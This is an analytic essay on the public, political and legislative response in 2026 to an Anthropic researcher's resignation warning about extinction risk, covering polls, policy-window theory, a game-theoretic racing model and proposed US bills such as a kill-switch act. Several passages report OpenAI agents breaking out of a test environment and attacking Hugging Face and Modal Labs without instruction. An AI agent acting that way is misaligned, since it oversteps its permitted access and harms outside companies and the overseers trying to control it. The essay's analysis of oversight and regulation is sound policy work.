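On 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as careful as they were.

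People still working at Anthropic then publicly backed him. Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

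Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That is about 18 times the 6.1 million that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million views in its first two days. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who saw Coxon's post is much smaller than 110 million.

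Very little of what Coxon and Hubinger wrote was new. Geoffrey Hinton had already put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20%. Nolan points to a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The technical evidence was public too. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and published its detailed report twelve days before Coxon's post.

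### Why people noticed the resignation

A resignation is much easier to follow than a technical report. Anyone can understand that a man left his job because he thinks the company's product could kill everyone. To see why the Hugging Face attack mattered, a reader has to know what an evaluation is, why the agents were supposed to stay inside a test environment, and what they were trying to achieve.

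Outsiders also understood the number differently. Axios notes that AI researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology nobody has built before. To other people, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

Coxon may also have been more believable than his former employers. People can suspect an executive who gives a warning of advertising how powerful the product is, but they have less reason to suspect this of someone who has just quit. Some suspected Hubinger of it because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. In a September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). When a consultancy tested arguments for taking catastrophic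 risks seriously, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives (Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026)).

But Leike and Sharma had quit as well. Lichtenberg argues that the audience had changed. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not a political issue. Early in 2026, opinion on data centres went from an even three-way split to majority opposition, and by September 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried that the centres would push up electricity prices. Many Americans were already angry with the AI industry when Coxon told them it was also risking their lives.

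Sharma's post, however, came out almost exactly when opinion on data centres turned, and it got a hundredth as many views. Anger about data centres can explain why warnings did better in 2026 than in 2023, but it can't easily explain such a large difference between February and September. The support from Coxon's colleagues and the Hugging Face attack probably explain more of that difference.

Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts happened to share a post first, and it can spread a false claim as easily as a true one. The size of a warning's audience is therefore poor evidence that the warning is sound. A well-founded warning can also go almost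 unnoticed, so it is risky for a plan to rely on one particular warning.

### Polls after the resignation

CBS News published the first of several national polls on 18 September. It found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development without stopping it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). The Economist and YouGov asked how serious the risks were (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)), and the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the pace of development (Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026)). The table compares these polls with Quinnipiac's and the one from June.

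| Pollster | Interviews in 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | 27% likely |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Do you worry that AI will act on its own to harm people? | Most do |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
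| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast |

The 27% from June and Quinnipiac's 73% come from different questions, so they don't show that alarm nearly tripled over the summer. The June question was about what will probably happen, while Quinnipiac's was about how people feel about what could happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could truthfully answer "not likely" to the first and "very concerned" to the second.

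Since 2023, YouGov has used a different wording, asking how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* complained that this is ambiguous too, because it isn't clear whether respondents should consider how likely that outcome is. In an earlier survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI, and 41% were concerned that one would end humanity. That figure isn't a baseline for Quinnipiac's 73% either, because "cause the end" is much stronger than "could potentially threaten".

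Comparisons are much more reliable when a pollster repeats a question. Quinnipiac did so in September, when 53% said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% said so in March, 11 points more than in April 2025. With about 1,200 people, sampling error alone is nearly 3 points, so the 2-point drop since March is not meaningful. Opinion had worsened before March, and by this measure the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did not worsen it further.

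This doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect. Someone who became terrified in September that superintelligence would cause extinction might still expect AI to help in daily life. But the steepest recorded change in opinion came in a year without a warning as famous as Coxon's. People's own experience of AI and news about jobs may have changed opinion more than any single event. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that seven in ten respondents already thought AI would cut jobs.

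Most people also did not come to see AI itself as the main threat. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This was two months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company without being told to. Fear of misuse and fear of losing control can both lead to independent safety tests. But someone worried mainly about criminals may be satisfied with stricter checks on who can use a model, which would do nothing about a model that deceives its developers.

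### Democrats, Republicans and the national average

According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 46% of Americans in August had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, almost the same as in late 2024. But over the same period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

Fear of extinction has also divided along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, after three years of rapid progress and increasingly serious incidents, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

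One likely reason is that people take cues from their party's leaders. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Republicans may therefore hear a warning about AI as criticism of the president. If so, a new incident could make liberals more worried and leave conservatives unmoved, and the chance of a response would depend on which party held power.

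The parties differ less over what to do. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, and 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development. Engagious tested six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis, and people supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

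So the public may accept rules for AI without first fearing extinction. But accepting a rule is easier than demanding one. A politician who ignores the 86% loses votes only if some of them care more about safety standards than about the candidates' other differences.

### What the polls cannot show about cause

None of these polls can isolate the effect of Coxon's resignation. YouGov's two figures for liberals are three years apart, so most of the rise may have come well before September. Quinnipiac's are six months apart, and in that time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter about slowing development, communities fought over data centres and an election campaign began. Some leaders of AI companies had also called for a slowdown.

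Three methods would give better evidence. A pollster who was already interviewing people in the week of 7 September could compare those who answered just before Coxon's post with those who answered just after. Another could interview the same people every few months to see who had changed their minds, not only how the average had moved. Researchers could also show the post to a random half of an experiment's participants and question all of them again several weeks later, because people may be alarmed on the day and then forget about it.

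Nearly all of this evidence is also American. Lichtenberg reports that in Britain, a former Treasury minister responded to Coxon's post by calling for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Two politicians' reactions are little evidence of what British voters think. Alarm in one country would be enough to change what its own companies do, but a company elsewhere could carry on.

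### AI in the midterm elections

The elections on 3 November were a harder test of public alarm about AI than any question about worry, because voters had to weigh AI against other issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports the results of an AP-NORC poll that asked 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October which issues were among the most important to their vote.

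| Issue | Among the most important |
|---|---|
| Economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| Iran war | 64% |
| AI | 35% |

The 35% can't be compared directly with the 6% in The Argument's poll, which let people name only two issues. Here they could name as many as they liked. The five figures in the table add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of these issues alone. AI ranked well below the leading issues in both polls, but we can't tell from them whether it had moved up.

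Gallup also found that the economy, health care and the war in Iran came first for voters (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). On election day, NBC's exit polls found voters most concerned with economic issues (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

Data centres caused much more public concern than AI in general. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue, and that large majorities opposed having one built in their own community. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% were against and 21% in favour. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor, as saying that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". This fits Jain's view that people act on what they can see. A data centre has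 a site and a planning application, it affects electricity bills, and residents know which local official to blame for it.

It is hard to tell how many votes the issue of data centres changed. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but many would have done so anyway. Most Republicans opposed a local data centre too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, which suggests other things mattered more to them.

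Voters who did put AI first also had no obvious party to support. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. When parties don't offer a clear choice on an issue, voters can't use an election to put much pressure on politicians about it, however strongly they feel.

So by November, the public alarm that the optimistic argument depends on had only partly developed. Concern was widespread, but the concerns that influenced votes were largely about power bills, land and jobs. Opposition to data centres could slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but it gives companies no reason to find out why their agents break the rules.

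### The issue-attention cycle

Even the concern of September might not last. The standard account of why public attention fades comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who set it out in 1972 in *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay prompted by the sudden popularity of environmentalism in the United States. He described what he called the issue-attention cycle, which has five stages:

1. A problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public pays little attention.
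2. A dramatic event makes the public notice. People are alarmed, and also confident that society can solve the problem if it tries.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Some people get discouraged, others avoid the subject because it frightens them, and others are simply bored. By now a newer issue is usually attracting attention.
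5. The problem enters a long limbo, in which interest occasionally revives for a short time.

Public attention depends on how new and dramatic an issue seems and how much a solution would demand of people, so it can fall while the danger stays the same or grows.

Downs thought the cycle was most likely when most people don't suffer much from a problem themselves, its causes greatly benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting enough, or doesn't stay exciting enough, to hold people's interest.

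The danger of losing control of AI has the first feature, since so far it has harmed very few people. It also has the second, because many people use AI every day and investors have put enormous sums into it. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, but even they would lose something if governments restricted it. The third feature fits badly, at least for now, because AI keeps producing news, and a takeoff would produce much more of it.

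The events of 2026 match the first two stages well. Researchers had published their estimates of the risk for years before Coxon's post made them famous. The broad support for safety standards and for slowing down resembles the confidence of the second stage. That support was easy to give, because no rule had yet cost people money or taken away a service they liked. In the Quinnipiac poll, respondents accepted slower development in principle, and 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. If a pause ever led to a fall in the stock market, the third stage would begin in earnest.

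Nobody can yet tell whether the fourth stage has begun. Three months is short compared with Downs's examples, and the polls from September and October did not repeat the same question often enough to reveal a decline. In late November The Economist/YouGov (2026) were still asking Americans whether AI was advancing too quickly and whether it needed more regulation, but this is better evidence that pollsters were still interested than that the public was.

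In the one measure repeated over a longer period, the share expecting more harm than good was almost as high in September as in March, which suggests that negative opinion persisted. But Downs's theory is about attention, and people can keep a low opinion of something they rarely think about.

New warnings may also arrive before people have forgotten the old ones. Suppose each warning adds one unit of public attention, and attention halves every three months. If a warning comes once a year, attention falls below 0.07 units before the next one, so each has to start almost from nothing. If a warning comes every three months, the level just after each one climbs towards

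1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

After the first few warnings, attention is close to 1 even at its lowest. The halving time is invented, but a takeoff of one to three years with frequent incidents would be closer to the second case than were most of the problems Downs had in mind. But the calculation assumes that the tenth warning alarms people as much as the first, which it won't if the Lemoine effect is strong.

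Downs also observed that governments often set up agencies, programmes and laws during the short period of intense interest, and that these usually outlast it. On this view, public alarm only has to last long enough for governments to write and pass rules and fund their enforcement, even if it fades before the takeoff ends. An agency with a budget and legal powers can keep working after most voters have stopped thinking about the problem.

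## Whether alarm produces restraint, law and safety funding

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed at least half a dozen bills on advanced AI, but Congress had passed none. Six companies had made voluntary promises at the White House. The strictest federal action of the year, a suspension of two AI models, had relied on an export law meant for other purposes. Widespread concern evidently isn't enough to produce a law, and political scientists have studied what else is needed.

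### How a shock becomes a law

The standard account is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and concluded that three processes run largely independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone powerful wants them. The political situation changes, for example when a different party takes control. Occasionally all three favour the same change at once, and Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window.

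Windows for policy change usually close quickly. Officials may decide they have dealt with the problem, give up after one failed attempt, or move to other jobs. Drafting a workable law and winning support for it often takes longer than the window lasts, so most proposals that pass were prepared beforehand.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. By his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm may follow, affects a particular place or group most, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. After earthquakes, Congress discussed how to limit the damage next time, because seismologists and engineers had organised and had proposals to offer. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts pressing for prevention, so Congress talked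 mainly about relief.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident meets most of Birkland's conditions, but it hurt very few people. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names only one other company that the agents broke into, Modal Labs. The attack left no victims who will keep asking their representatives what has changed, as thousands of survivors do after an earthquake.

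### A success: thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in October 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies. The manufacturer withdrew it in Germany in November 1961. The drug had not gone on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had held up the application since September 1960 while she asked for better evidence of safety.

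Most Americans learned of this on 15 July 1962, when *The Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since December 1959 and had introduced a bill in 1961, largely to bring down prices. Other senators had weakened the bill a month before the story came out. After the story ran, Congress strengthened the bill and passed it without opposition. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

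The law required manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked and to get the agency's explicit approval before selling it. Previously, a drug could go on sale if the agency didn't object in time.

The new requirement that drugs be proven effective had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, but nobody had properly checked what it did to a fetus. Congress required proof of effectiveness because Kefauver already had a bill that dealt with it, though his main proposals on prices did not survive. The law was still a great improvement, but its contents depended at least as much on the existing bill as on the disaster.

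Kefauver also had advantages that AI legislators lack. Nobody seriously disputed that thalidomide had caused the deformities, and few Americans had to give up a product they were already using.

### A failure: COVID-19 and risky virus research

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as an example of a wasted warning. Before 2020, some biosecurity experts feared that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic, because dangerous germs escaped from laboratories fairly regularly. They worried most about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus deadlier or more infectious to study it. Then COVID-19 killed millions of people, and nobody could rule out that a laboratory leak had started it.

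Restricting the riskiest experiments would have caused little disruption, since few laboratories do them, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the benefits so far have been negligible. Yet in August 2025 the research was continuing in most of the world. They suspect the pandemic may even have made restrictions harder to pass, because the subject had become partisan.

A good reply is that the pandemic was a poor test, because its origin remained in dispute. Governments saw a shortage of vaccines and hospital beds and spent heavily on both. Clearer evidence about laboratories had produced restraint before. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous strain of bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom, though nobody died. These accidents had an obvious cause, and they led the government to stop new funding that October for gain-of-function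 research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pandemic had not led to restrictions even after several years.

In May 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for it, but add that countries have done little to coordinate.

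The 2014 accidents are the more encouraging precedent for AI, since a company can often confirm that its own system caused an incident. But the 2014 pause applied only to public funding, and the government lifted it in December 2017. A government can't restrain the leading AI companies by withholding research grants, because they don't depend on them.

### Why a warning might not slow a race

Even if everyone accepts what a warning means, rivals may still feel they have to race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a mathematical model of two rivals, such as the United States and China, each deciding whether to be the first to deploy AGI. Its main quantities are:

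- V, the value of an aligned AGI;
- D, the damage each side suffers if the AGI is misaligned;
- π, the probability that it is aligned, which rises with the time spent on safety research;
- S, the share of V that goes to the side that comes second;
- I, the cost of deploying.

The side that deploys first can expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other side can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines include the expected damage, (1 − π)D, because a catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it. To decide whether to go first, a side compares the two lines, and the damage cancels out. Going first is better whenever V is above

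I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the catastrophe has no effect on this racing threshold. It does affect whether deployment is worth the risk at all. The first side's expected payoff is positive only if V is above

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π)

The table shows both thresholds for I = 1, π = 0.8 and S = 0, which means the winner takes everything. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Damage if misaligned (D) | Going first beats coming second if V is above | Deployment is worth the risk if V is above |
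|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A side in this region deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first. Suppose a frightening accident convinces both sides that D is 100 rather than 10. They still deploy at exactly the same point as before, but are more likely to regret it.

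A warning can even speed up the race if each side believes its own system is safer. Suppose each gives its own AGI a 0.8 chance of being aligned and its rival's only 0.7. Going first then has the further benefit of preventing the more dangerous deployment, and the racing threshold falls to

(I − 0.1 × D) ÷ 0.8

The threshold falls from about 0.63 when D is 5 to zero when D is 10. At zero, each side would deploy even a worthless system to keep the other from going first. Tan points out that the heads of several AI companies have given roughly this justification for joining the race.

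### The assumptions behind the result

Tan's result depends on a comparison between deploying first and deploying second, which leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. Waiting gives no protection if a rival is certain to deploy, but a rival that has seen the same warning might hold back too.

A small extension of the model shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if the first side waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody does. With S = 0, the threshold for deploying becomes

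(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) ÷ π

If q is 1, this is Tan's racing threshold. If q is 0.9, a warning that raises D from 10 to 100 raises the threshold from 1.5 to 3.75, so even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back makes the size of the catastrophe matter. But a side that values AGI at a thousand times its cost would still deploy.

A warning may also change π, each side's confidence in alignment. If an incident lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4 for both sides, Tan's own racing threshold doubles to 2.5, because winning is worth less if the winner can't control the AI. The Hugging Face attack provided at least as much evidence about how well companies control their systems as about how much damage a failure could do.

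Tan's assumption that the winner takes nearly everything is also open to doubt. Several AI companies now earn large revenues without being first. If the runner-up kept 30% of the prize, the racing threshold in the example would rise from 1.25 to about 3.1. Someone who expects a fast takeoff will find this assumption more plausible, since a short lead would then be worth much more.

Tan discusses a more hopeful RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. They found that two sides can both hold back, with neither gaining by racing ahead alone, if the harm from misalignment would outweigh the benefit of going first. Tan replies that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, while his describes a race already under way. If he is right, it would be much easier to agree on restraint early, when people have the least evidence that they need it.

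He concludes that a warning shot will help only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could require developers to pay a large deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. In his model, the deposit has to be twice D to remove the problem entirely. Nobody could afford that if D is human extinction, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold. Governments could also guarantee the runner-up a share of the prize. That share would need to be 40% with D at 10 and about 49% with D at 100.

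### What happened in 2026

The table lists the main American responses and their status in early December.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June–July | Federal officials have two Anthropic models suspended and the full release of GPT-5.6 delayed | Binding, but temporary |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed, in a House committee |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" statement | Voluntary |
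| September | Senate proposals from John Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley | Proposed |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
| 19 November | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed |
| 3 December | First deadlines under the accord | Voluntary |
| Early December | MONITOR Act and draft SAFE AI Act | Proposed |

#### The binding measures

The only legally binding measures covered here came before most of the public alarm. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. According to Axios, this pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export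 controls. Officials then found similar abilities in GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and restrict who could use it.

So the government can stop a release within weeks when it wants to. But officials were worried about hacking, and they didn't need a new law or angry voters to act. They also had few published rules, so this power depends on a few officials' judgement and can disappear if they change their minds. In September a coalition of organisations asked the administration to release its framework for reviewing frontier models (the most advanced ones), so that Congress could use it in writing legislation (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

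#### The kill switch bill

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Several advocacy groups endorsed it the same day (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). Writing a bill and gathering endorsements in two days is hard, so much of the work had probably happened before the disclosure, as Kingdon would expect.

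Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Such orders are for loss of control, such as an AI system contributing to at least ten deaths or more than $100 million in damage (Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*).

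The bill that Lieu and Moran introduced in response to the Hugging Face attack fits that incident even less well than the 1962 law fitted thalidomide. Its reporting rule might not have applied to the attack, because the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test, and OpenAI had never released the main model involved. A shutdown order also depends on someone recognising the danger in time, which OpenAI's staff failed to do.

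#### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at first and 1,324 within days. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down in case AI began improving itself faster than people could understand or control, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

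In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that this modesty helped. People could sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down, and without endorsing any particular view of the danger. In Kingdon's terms, the signatories were preparing a proposal before they needed it.

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky pointed out that some of the signatories ran AI companies and "could just stop". Other critics suspected that the largest companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, whose chief scientist at Meta had signed, complained the same day that rival laboratories talked almost entirely about doom.

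Sinofsky's criticism is partly fair. A company can always stop, and Anthropic delayed one training run in November. But if the others carry on, a company that stops gives up its influence and may not make anyone much safer. Executives who mean what they signed could still promise publicly to slow down if their main rivals do, and say what evidence they would accept. That would lower q in the extended model, with very little downside for their companies.

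#### Congress before the elections

Jacob Coxon resigned less than two months before the midterms, which left Congress little time to legislate. In mid-September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone. By then Kennedy was about to introduce his own kill switch bill, Hawley had a safety bill, and Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but senators said that none of these proposals was moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus, and the president still opposed regulation.

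#### The White House Accord

President Trump preferred to rely on promises from AI companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". It provides for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord makes self-regulation Washington's official answer to the safety failures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a sign that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

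The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

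The July attack seems to have influenced the details of the controls. One of their purposes is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is corrective action of a kind, taken within five months of the attack. But the companies choose their own auditors, and missing a deadline breaks no law. In Tan's model, promises like these would change little, because they don't make an unsafe deployment more expensive or give the runner-up a larger share.

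### The bills before Congress

The most serious proposals came after public attention had peaked. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws, although the original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing some new obligations on developers.

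| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval for each release | Models must meet government standards, even before internal use |

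The SAFE AI Act addresses the problems in this dispute most directly. Its tests of models before internal use would cover prototypes like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Officials could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models cause others. This liability comes closest to the change in payoffs that Tan recommends, though he wants the money in advance because nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

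The draft's greatest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would start only after 18 months.

Elections can also open a policy window, and Democrats won both chambers in November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass his bill before then. But Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to override him. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, thinks Trump might have to reconsider on AI, because it is one of the few subjects on which both parties want to act. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and would need the support of dozens more Republicans to survive a veto.

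### The objection about China

The most common argument against restraint is that it would let China take the lead. When Pacing the Frontier came out, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" In January Sacks had warned that the United States could lose the AI race because of too much pessimism (Bove 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

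The worry is reasonable. Chinese developers release strong models that anyone can download, and Axios reports that these are closing the gap with American ones. If American companies stopped on their own, the first system capable of irreversible harm might come from a developer with weaker safety practices, and Americans would have no say over it.

But the objection applies to only some kinds of restraint. Reporting incidents, protecting model weights from theft and testing models before release take some time, but they don't require a company to stop developing. Better security would help preserve an American lead. On 27 July, Amodei called for both compulsory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China build powerful models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

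The objection also holds only if winning is worth something. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence will probably be aligned has a strong reason to want a friendly country to build it, but if it probably won't be, the likely result is a disaster for everyone, including the winner. Much of the disagreement about China is therefore a disagreement about alignment. A country can also use part of its lead for safety work. A developer six months ahead could devote three months to it and still be first, provided its rivals didn't speed up.

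For a longer slowdown, both countries would have to agree. Some of the experts Nolan cites suggest something like nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and can check that the other is keeping them. The two governments have made one small agreement of this kind. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give up much for this, but both would have to give up far more to limit AI development. Inspectors would also have to find computing clusters and work out what they were being used for.

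Tan thinks verification would help most at the beginning. If inspectors can show that a rival is years away from AGI, the leader has no need to hurry. But a report that the rival is almost ready could set off a sprint. He therefore recommends combining inspection with a guaranteed share of the benefits. On this argument, the tools the signatories asked for in July would be much more useful if governments had them well before they needed them.

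The stock market, like China, is an obstacle to slowing AI development. Roughly 40% of the American market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. Even if China slowed down equally, a slowdown could cost millions of Americans some of their savings, and politicians would have to defend it to them.

### Money for safety research

Alarm could also help by bringing money to alignment research. This funding needs no new regulation and takes nothing from voters. Reliable totals for it are hard to find, partly because each company decides what to call safety research. Work that stops a chatbot from insulting customers may count, although it contributes little to controlling a superintelligence. The table lists some of the best-known commitments up to 2025.

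| Date | Funder | Commitment | Connection with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | British government | £100 million for an AI taskforce | The money came first, and the focus on safety grew afterwards |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | A fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for aligning superintelligence | OpenAI cited the risk of extinction |
| Early 2024 | US Congress | Up to $10 million for the new AI Safety Institute | Followed the concern and the executive order of 2023 |
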